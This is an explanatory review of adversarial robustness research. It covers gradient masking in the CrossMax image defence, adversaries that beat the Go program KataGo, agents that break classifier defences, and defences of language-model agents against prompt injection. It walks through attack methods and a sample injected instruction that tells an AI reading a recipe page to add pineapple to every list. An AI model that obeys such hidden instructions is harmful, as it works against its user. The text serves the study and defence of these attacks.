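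To change this answer, the attacker has to fool a second layer. If the early layer's score for the car rises from 1 to 5, the medians become −1, −1 and 0, and the car wins. Having to fool another layer is a real obstacle, but the rule also obscures which changes would help the attacker. Raising the last layer's car score from 12 to 20 changes none of the medians, so the gradient through that layer is zero. The cat's result stays at exactly 0 until a second layer is fooled. Only the early layer affects the car's result, and as its score rises, a different layer may start to determine that result instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this switching as a cat-and-mouse game that makes the attack harder. The switching also makes gradients a poor guide for the attacker, which is how gradient masking begins.

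An early test gave some reason for doubt. Ten ordinary ResNet18 networks, each easy to fool, were combined and attacked as a group at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with the plain median, 22% with both subtractions added in the published order, and 0% with their order reversed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so perturbations that fooled most of the ten probably existed for many more of the images, and the attack may have missed them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran a similar comparison on a self-ensemble and took the result as a sign that CrossMax was not masking gradients.

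### Why the results were convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack meant for classifiers that make random choices, at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked input only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
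| Three self-ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| The same with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

The best leaderboard models at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. A model that had never trained on an attacked image seemed to match the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record by more than five points, while keeping over 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table also suggests that most of the single network's CIFAR-10 robustness came from the input transformation.

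The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so their sampling error is about four points, as large as the adversarially trained model's lead over the record. Accuracy under the individual attacks was also lower than the headline figures. In the same results, the single self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 has 43.75% accuracy under one of the two attacks, while its headline figure is 53.12%. The headline figure probably comes from classifying the finished adversarial images again with fresh noise, which leads the model to classify some of them correctly.

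The perturbations were perhaps more persuasive than the scores, because they contained recognisable traces of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will usually be robust. This was plausible because Tsipras and colleagues had seen gradients that match human perception in adversarially trained networks. One would also not expect a defence that merely scrambled its gradients to produce such pictures.

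But a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful is not necessarily robust. In side experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers using perturbations written as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. These attacks also produced recognisable images, good enough to use the classifiers as image generators. Much of the resemblance seems to come from the coarse patterns, which can appear without the model being robust.

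### What the adapted attack corrected

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had already broken many earlier defences. In the corrected version of February 2025, a CIFAR-10 model had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. As the researchers adapted the attack step by step, accuracy fell to 54.0%, then 32.6%, 27.5% and 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 48% to about 14%.

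They attributed AutoAttack's failure to gradient masking caused by the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions. The random noise is several times as large as the attacker's budget, and together with the random shifts it makes the gradient different on every run. EOT corrects for this by averaging the gradient over many runs.

Averaging over noise does not make CrossMax's median respond to every layer, so an attacker needs a different method. The attacker can compute gradients through a smoother rule, such as the plain average, and use the real CrossMax only to check whether the image fools the defence. In the example above, the average responds to all three layers, so the attacker can use its gradient to raise the car's score in the two layers that still classify the image as a cat. This applies the principle behind BPDA to the end of the network instead of the beginning.

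A single run of PGD may also stall on such an uneven loss surface, so the adaptive attack ran in rounds (up to 20 in the original code), each starting from the image the previous one had reached.

No single correction explains the whole drop. The largest step removed 21.4 points and the last one 16.2. A tester who stopped after the first step, at 54.0%, would still have ranked the defence well above Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model, which has 44.04% under AutoAttack. After the second step, the defence was below that model. When several parts of a defence mask gradients, removing one cause can leave most of the apparent robustness, and the tester may mistake what remains for real robustness.

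### The error in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attributed this partly to an error in how the attack limited changes across rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel value within the budget of 8/255 from the round's starting image. But from the second round on, the starting image had already been attacked, so the total change grew from 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, or 20 times the budget. One attacked image that Fort examined differed from the original by 83/255 and was visibly damaged.

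Fort found the error in December 2024, after an independent version of the attack failed to reproduce the results. Jie Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged it within days. Comparing the final image with the untouched original would have caught the error. That check belongs in any evaluation, because an attack only counts as successful if it stays within the threat model. The correction raised the defence's accuracy from nearly zero to 11.3% and about 14%, still far below the robustness originally claimed.

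Fort also objected that the attacked model came from a quick public demonstration. A stronger version, which used all 54 ResNet152 layers that have classifiers attached, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. This figure is preliminary, and another attack might lower it. It is already less than half of both the 48.16% first reported and the 42.67% that adversarial training had achieved.

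Another objection is that some successful attacks change what people see, even within the budget. In those cases the model has arguably made no mistake. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more images on CIFAR-10, but they estimated that human accuracy would still be near 90%. Ambiguous images could therefore explain about ten percentage points of lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive attack left the model wrong on almost 89% of images. Fort's two hand-picked examples are not enough to show that CIFAR-100 is very different.

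The re-evaluation used only 100 test images, so a result of 11.3% has a sampling error of about three points. It also covered only models without adversarial training, so the 78.13% and 51.28% reported for adversarially trained models remain untested. Those models may well be more robust than the ones that Jie Zhang and colleagues broke, but adversarial training could account for most of their real robustness, and AutoAttack alone cannot separate its contribution from that of the masking.

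### Abrupt switches in an earlier design

The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which keeps only the k strongest activations in each layer, had failed for a related reason in 2020. With k = 1, activations of 3.0 and 2.9 become 3.0 and 0. If the attacker lowers the first to 2.8, the output jumps to 0 and 2.9. Just before the jump, the gradient contains no information about the second activation. A network with thousands of such switches has a loss surface with many small jumps, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the loss beyond the next jump.

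In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by ignoring the network's gradient. They measured the loss at many random points around the image and estimated the general slope from the differences, which averages out abrupt changes in the loss. Robust accuracy fell to 0%, well below the accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences in that study, five of them detectors, with tools that were already well known. They concluded that designers mainly needed more thorough testing, rather than new attack techniques.

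They also described how to build a useless defence that would do well under AutoAttack. It starts with a model on which attacks that only query the outputs tend to fail, as they often do on randomised models, and adds a rounding layer so that the gradient attacks fail too. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a new architecture than for an ordinary network with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study because it doesn't change the computation at test time.

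### Networks with a limited slope

A change of architecture can also provide a guarantee. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d can never move its list of class scores by more than L·d. No ℓ2 change can then alter the answer if it is smaller than

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5. The smallest change that closes the gap moves each score by 0.25, which is a combined movement of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354. Because L is 1, the input must move at least that far. The formula gives the same result, 0.5/1.414.

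As with randomized smoothing, masked gradients cannot inflate this radius. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which can stop PGD from working, multiplies both the gap and L by 1,000, so R does not change.

Keeping L small is difficult. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 20 layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, which is too large for a useful certificate. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a constant of about 1, for example by using matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. The certificate then takes almost no extra computation at test time, whereas randomized smoothing has to classify thousands of noisy copies of each input. The restriction also prevents small details from changing the network's output sharply, which tends to lower its clean accuracy.

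The certified radii are also modest. A common CIFAR-10 test uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.141). An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally uses up that budget at 0.65/255 per value, about a twelfth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. Comparing certified accuracy at this radius directly with RobustBench's 73.71% would therefore be misleading.

### Architectures that help adversarial training

Some design changes help by making adversarial training work better. Vision transformers and some recent convolutional networks begin by cutting the image into separate squares and processing each one in a single step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein replaced this first stage with a few layers of small, overlapping filters. After adversarial training, the altered networks were more robust to ℓ∞ changes, and the improvement was greater for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, which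 the training had not included.

On CIFAR-10, the gains from architecture have been small compared with those from data. Peng and colleagues (2023) redesigned the WideResNet-70-16 and reached 71.07% robust accuracy, 0.38 points above the standard design's 70.69% in the same year. Wang and colleagues beat the previous best by 4.6 points using better synthetic images. Such an architectural gain is still easier to trust than one from CrossMax, because the altered network has no random steps or abrupt switches, and attackers can use the same methods as before.

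### Whether AI agents can break defences

To break a defence like CrossMax, an expert has to work out which parts mask the gradient and how to replace them. Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether language-model agents can do this. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and 24 simpler versions from a course on attacking such defences. The agent receives the code, a working version of the defended classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

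General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then divided the task into the four stages a human attacker would follow: run the classifier on an image, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to PGD. With this help, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course exercises but only about 13% of the research defences.

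Many failures were software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures involved the same difficulty as CrossMax. In one case, the agent could not differentiate a step, so it invented a gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which carried no information about how to fool the classifier. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could follow the gradients but never worked out how to repair them. Giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

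The results improved within months. In the July 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini*, a more recent study, agents modified more than 30 known attacks on language models and devised new ones that worked better.

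## Three defences for a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, but in 2022 it lost almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): two forms of adversarial training and a change of architecture. With some search, all three defended programs nearly always beat the original attacker, but they all lost to newly trained ones.

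### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is usually safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

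The attack on KataGo uses a ring of stones, or cyclic group. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape.

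In a simplified version, the inner group has three liberties, the ring has six, and the two groups share none. KataGo is to move and needs three moves to capture the inner group, while the attacker needs six to capture the ring. KataGo can therefore play elsewhere three times and still win the race, but a fourth move elsewhere loses the ring. Human players see this easily. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

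### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. Each step of the search that evaluates a position counts as one visit, so more visits per move mean a deeper search and stronger play. At 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 network was already much stronger than the best humans. KataGo learned by self-play, training its network to predict the results of the search and of the games it played against itself.

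Wang and colleagues changed this procedure to train an attacking program, the adversary, to beat one particular opponent, the victim. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it queries the victim's network for the move. This requires only grey-box access, meaning that the adversary can use the network's outputs but not its weights or gradients. Training starts against weak early versions of KataGo that play without search and moves on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rises.

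The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack against the patched program, the adversary learned the cyclic attack. It won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

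The adversary is not a strong player, since amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and used the same strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it never trained against.

### Why Go should favour the defender

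Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed an easy place to achieve robustness. KataGo is far better than humans at its task, whereas image classifiers often are not. An attacker in Go has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass, while an attacker of an image classifier can make small changes to thousands of pixel values. Go also has no built-in conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance, because a perfect player would do well against every opponent. A classifier may have to give up fragile features that help it on clean images in order to become robust. Finally, an attack in Go can't make the right answer ambiguous, as a pixel change of 8/255 sometimes does in a small photograph.

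Self-play also resembles adversarial training, because the program keeps meeting an opponent that tries to beat it. Idealised versions converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a program learning to beat itself can also go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one alternative and loses to the other. The 2022 results showed a similar circle in Go, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

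Go has no perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways. A program should not make game-losing blunders that a human of ordinary skill would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation. Giving it more search should quickly correct its mistakes. As with robust accuracy, any measured result is only an upper bound on robustness.

### Training on hand-made positions

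KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new variants. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. The program plays both sides from a dangerous position and learns how the game turns out, without facing the adversary.

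This defence worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Even without search, that network won 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks with this defence, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, but carried it out slightly differently.

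The December 2023 network had received more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues continued training the same adversary against it, and the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The retrained adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests the defence had left it fewer ways to win.

They also found a different attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that network is superhuman. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo plays a pointless move, which lets the adversary capture two KataGo stones. KataGo then tries to capture a stone in return, but this would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. The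 adversary uses the extra time to rescue a group that had seemed lost.

This blunder is surprising because KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. However, the attack works only if KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

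In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while the adversary was still improving because games against a deeply searching victim take a lot of compute.

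### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people noticing an attack and collecting positions from it. Tseng and colleagues automated the process with iterated adversarial training. Starting from the undefended 2022 network and its original adversary, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim on a mixture of games, 18% of them against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate levels off.
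2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it until the adversary wins most games or uses up its computing allowance.

The self-play games were meant to preserve ordinary strength. In preliminary tests, training on a larger share of games against the adversary often made the program much weaker. The final victim was still clearly superhuman, but the undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Ordinary and worst-case play may not conflict in Go in principle, but this defence weakened the program's ordinary play.

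Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it faced, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though every adversary followed a strategy that a weak human player could beat.

The last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and especially the shape of the group inside. That shape makes almost no difference to a human defender.

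A fairer test of the defence is an attacker that took no part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained one from the early version that did not yet build rings. It still learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games against the victim at 512 visits. A second, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91%. Both used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim, but this was not the main reason for their success, since they still won more than half of their games with only 64.

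At 4,096 visits, however, the two new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games, so the nine rounds had given the victim some protection when it searched deeply. The extent of that protection is uncertain, because adversary training can stall for a long time and then improve suddenly, as it did for the original adversary. The last adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits, so successful attacks exist at that depth, even if the two new adversaries did not find them.

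### Replacing the convolutional network

The cyclic attack works on at least six superhuman Go programs, and all of those with published designs use convolutional networks. Small filters in each layer of these networks combine information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of a ring usually has to pass through many layers. Wu suggested that the networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* also suspected convolutions, and compared training against each new attack to squeezing a balloon, which moves the bulge without removing it.

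If convolutions cause the weakness, a program without them should not have it. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can compare every patch of the board with every other in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play rather than on KataGo's games, which might have passed on the weakness.

The transformer program was slower to train and weaker than a convolutional one with the same computation per move. With 32,768 visits it reached the level of the best humans, and its estimated rating at 65,536 visits was above any human's. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

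The transformer has the same weakness, so convolutions are not necessary to cause it. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same procedure, and it too was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer. The adversary is therefore probably not exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers.

The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, which suggests that the problem isn't just that 16 layers are too few to follow a ring around a large board. In a position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the program judged the original position correctly too.

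The experiment doesn't rule out a better architecture. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started from 24 openings already containing a ring, the original adversary won 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. This is a large improvement, but the adversary had not trained against either network. All three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against that adversary, so the result is weak evidence of how the mixed network would fare against a new adversary.

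### What the attacks cost

The table gives computing costs in days of work by one V100, an older data-centre graphics card. "New training" is the cost beyond the adversary that each attack started from, and the last column compares the adversary's whole training, including that starting point, with the victim's:

| Victim | Adversary | Wins (victim's visits) | New training, GPU-days | Total as share of victim's |
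|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096) | 1,098 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) | 293 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the nine | 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% (512) | 1,237 | 5% |
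| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

An attacker starting from an existing adversary needed only 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train it. The 467% figure for the transformer mostly reflects how little training that victim had received, just 563 GPU-days, rather than strong resistance to attack.

Most of the victim's training taught it ordinary Go, so these shares don't show that attacking takes less compute than defending. Learning to resist a known attack took little extra compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo's hand-made positions probably took even less compute, since they appeared in well under 1% of its games.

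Defence is difficult because somebody has to find each attack before the victim can train on it. The attacker also acts last and needs only one attack that works. For the last of the nine adversaries, the 26% includes compute from the earlier rounds, which also counts towards the victim's total. An outsider without those earlier adversaries and victims might need as much compute again to find a comparable attack. The two new adversaries used less compute, but they succeeded only against shallow search.

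Adversarial training defeated the attacks that KataGo had trained against and made at least some new ones harder to find, but it did not make KataGo robust by any of the three definitions. KataGo still made blunders that an amateur could avoid, the attacks still needed only a modest share of the victim's computation, and the best attacks worked even when KataGo used tens of thousands of visits.

### Why the protection did not spread

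Tseng and colleagues attribute the defences' failure to poor generalisation from the attacks they have seen and too little variety in training. PGD training of an image classifier makes new attacks for every batch of images, whereas the Go victim faced only nine adversaries, all closely related, in its whole defence training.

Wu gives a more specific account in a reply to *Beyond the Board*. Large groups in Go can race to capture one another in an enormous number of ways. Self-play covers the ordinary ones reasonably well, but rings are so rare that the network never learns a general rule for them and keeps many separate flaws. Each adversary happens to find and exploit one or two of these flaws without discovering the others. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that, before Wu added his positions, rings appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of games.

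Results from the newer adversaries support this. The adversary with the larger ring, trained against the May 2024 network, also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against the December network. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 36% against the December network at 4,096 visits without any training against it. The weaknesses were evidently already there, and earlier attacks had not found them. This doesn't fit the image of a balloon, in which closing one weakness creates another.

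Self-play itself may also be to blame. Training a program only against itself gives it little incentive to explore strategies that neither side would choose. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, neither side will attack one, and the mistake goes uncorrected. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies a related gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can identify the best moves. A program trained by self-play may win most of its games without always choosing the best move.

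But self-play cannot be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained their 19 × 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional network still lost most of its games from ring positions. Those networks are far weaker than KataGo, so the comparison is rough. But human games presumably also contain few such rings, and a shortage of examples would explain both cases.

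A commenter on *Beyond the Board* had suspected convolutions but conceded that the transformer result counted against that explanation. The commenter then proposed that the attacks put the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The effect of deeper search on the cyclic attacks fits this idea, because the decisive mistake can come long before the capture. Wu replied that the gift attack is different, since KataGo misses a sequence of only two or three moves. Distance may therefore make rings harder to judge without causing every failure.

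### KataGo since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024. That month, the project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. KataGo was still collecting training games from volunteers in mid-2025, so current versions have probably had much more training on rings. Nobody knows whether they can resist a newly trained adversary, and the earlier networks also looked safe until somebody trained one against them.

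Tseng and colleagues still think a robust Go program may be possible. They suggest faster ways of finding attacks, so that the victim can train against many more of them, and training with a varied population of opponents instead of one copy of the program. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is learning to beat it. This would remove the advantage every adversary here had of unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed.

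## Language-model agents trained against hidden instructions

Tseng and colleagues suggested that a Go program might become robust if it trained against many more attacks from more varied opponents. Developers of language-model agents already train them on thousands of automatically generated attacks. Familiar attacks almost never work on the best of these agents, but attackers who can keep trying still sometimes succeed. In one study, the agent trained on a larger collection of attacks was easier to mislead than the one trained on a smaller collection.

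An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, over several steps to carry out a user's request. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a recipe page and put the ingredients on a shopping list. The page's author has added a line asking any AI that reads it to put a pineapple on every list. If the agent adds one, it has treated part of the page as an instruction from its user. Fortune (2025) describes more serious possibilities, such as an agent sharing the user's emails or draining a bank account.

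Refusing the task would not help the user, who asked for something harmless and needs the ingredients on that page. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, which counts as a hijack, and how often it finishes the user's task. Like robust accuracy, the hijack rate depends on the attack, and the measured rate is a lower bound on the true one.

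### Why text has no perturbation budget

When an attacker alters a photograph that an agent sees, researchers can still limit how much each pixel value changes, as in the tests of purifiers on shopping pages. Text has no such measure, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

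Text is also discrete. PGD can raise a pixel value by 2/255, but it cannot move a word slightly from "apple" towards "pear". A gradient can suggest which word to replace, but replacing a word is a large change, and the gradient may predict its effect poorly. Agents also call tools between stretches of text, and an attacker cannot differentiate through a web search. He and colleagues tested their agents only with attacks that need no gradients.

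Researchers do not agree on a set of allowed changes comparable to the 8/255 limit for images. The threat model usually specifies where the attacker can write. In *PIPETTE*, the attacker can write any text into what the tools return, but cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible insertions of 20 tokens. A developer who wants to train against the worst case, as in Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective, has no equivalent of PGD to approximate it and has to rely on whatever attacks a search finds.

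### Filtering and marking the input

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues tested text versions of the earlier defences on chat models. They tried detecting unusual text, rewording the input and adversarial training. They found adaptive attacks harder to carry out than on images, because the methods for optimising text were weak and required a lot of computation.

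Newer defences of the same kinds protect agents. Spotlighting marks where untrusted text begins and ends, and Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that look for injections, and the system discards any document they flag. CaMeL is a separation design, and PIPETTE is He and colleagues' own training method. This table gives averages over five fixed attacks on agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

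| Defence | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Spotlighting | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% |
| Sandwiching | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

Agents with either classifier did slightly better than the undefended agent on clean tasks, but filtering can make an agent finish fewer tasks under attack. With one of the five attacks, PromptGuard cut hijacks from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 31.90% without a defence. Discarding a flagged document also discards the information the user needed, so an attacker who can no longer hijack the agent can still stop it from finishing the task. The comparison slightly overstates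 the loss from filtering, because the 31.90% includes runs in which the undefended agent finished the user's task and also obeyed the attacker.

A filter that removes only the injected passage would avoid this drawback. PromptArmor prompts a language model to detect any injection in a text and quote it for deletion. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it with the open model Qwen3-8B as the filter. On one benchmark, the filter flagged only 21% of attacks. It also tended to paraphrase the passage instead of quoting it, so the deletion step found matching text in under 1% of flagged cases. Even if every flagged attack counts as blocked, the attack success rate falls only from 63.6% to 50.2%. PromptArmor's designers report better results with stronger models, so this test shows mainly that a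 small model is a poor filter.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL redesigns the whole system around two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, a short program that lists the tools to call. The other reads the untrusted text and returns the data the plan needs, but has no access to tools. For the shopping list, the plan might be to open the page, extract the ingredients and add them to the list. A hidden instruction to send an email would have no effect, because the plan includes no email and the model that reads the page cannot send one.

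The protection therefore doesn't depend on a model recognising the injection, but the attacker can still influence the data. For example, the second model might report pineapple as an ingredient, and the plan would add it to the list. This influence may account for some of the remaining 1.71% of hijacks.

On 97 clean tasks, the Qwen3-4B agent finished 56 with CaMeL and 60 without it. The agent using Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, finished 40 with CaMeL and 39 without, so any loss on clean tasks is small and uncertain. Under attack, CaMeL lowered the Qwen agent's completion rate from 44.48% to 37.05%. He and colleagues attribute such losses to tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual, a plan written before the agent reads the manual cannot contain those steps.

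### When more training attacks did not help

Early training defences, such as StruQ and SecAlign, used injections that people wrote by hand or from templates. Developers now often train a second language model to write the injections, rewarding it whenever the agent obeys one. This model finds attacks to train against, as PGD does for image classifiers. Developers collect the successful injections and train the agent to finish the user's task despite them.

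He et al. tested whether a stronger attacker supplies better training examples, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one agent on each tool's successful injections and tested both agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither agent had seen.

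They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for its own successful runs, while supervised training makes it copy the actions that the original agent took without an attack. The table gives the hijack rate under the most successful of the three attacks:

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
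|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection led to a higher hijack rate in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is large. In that comparison, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked versus 11, a gap of 20 points. The standard error would be about 11 points if the two sets of results were independent, so the gap could still be partly luck. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks (2.5 or 5 points). The Qwen agent trained on PISmith's attacks also finished more clean tasks than the one trained on RL-Hammer's (60.82% versus 54.64%), so it may have been more likely to carry out instructions of any kind.

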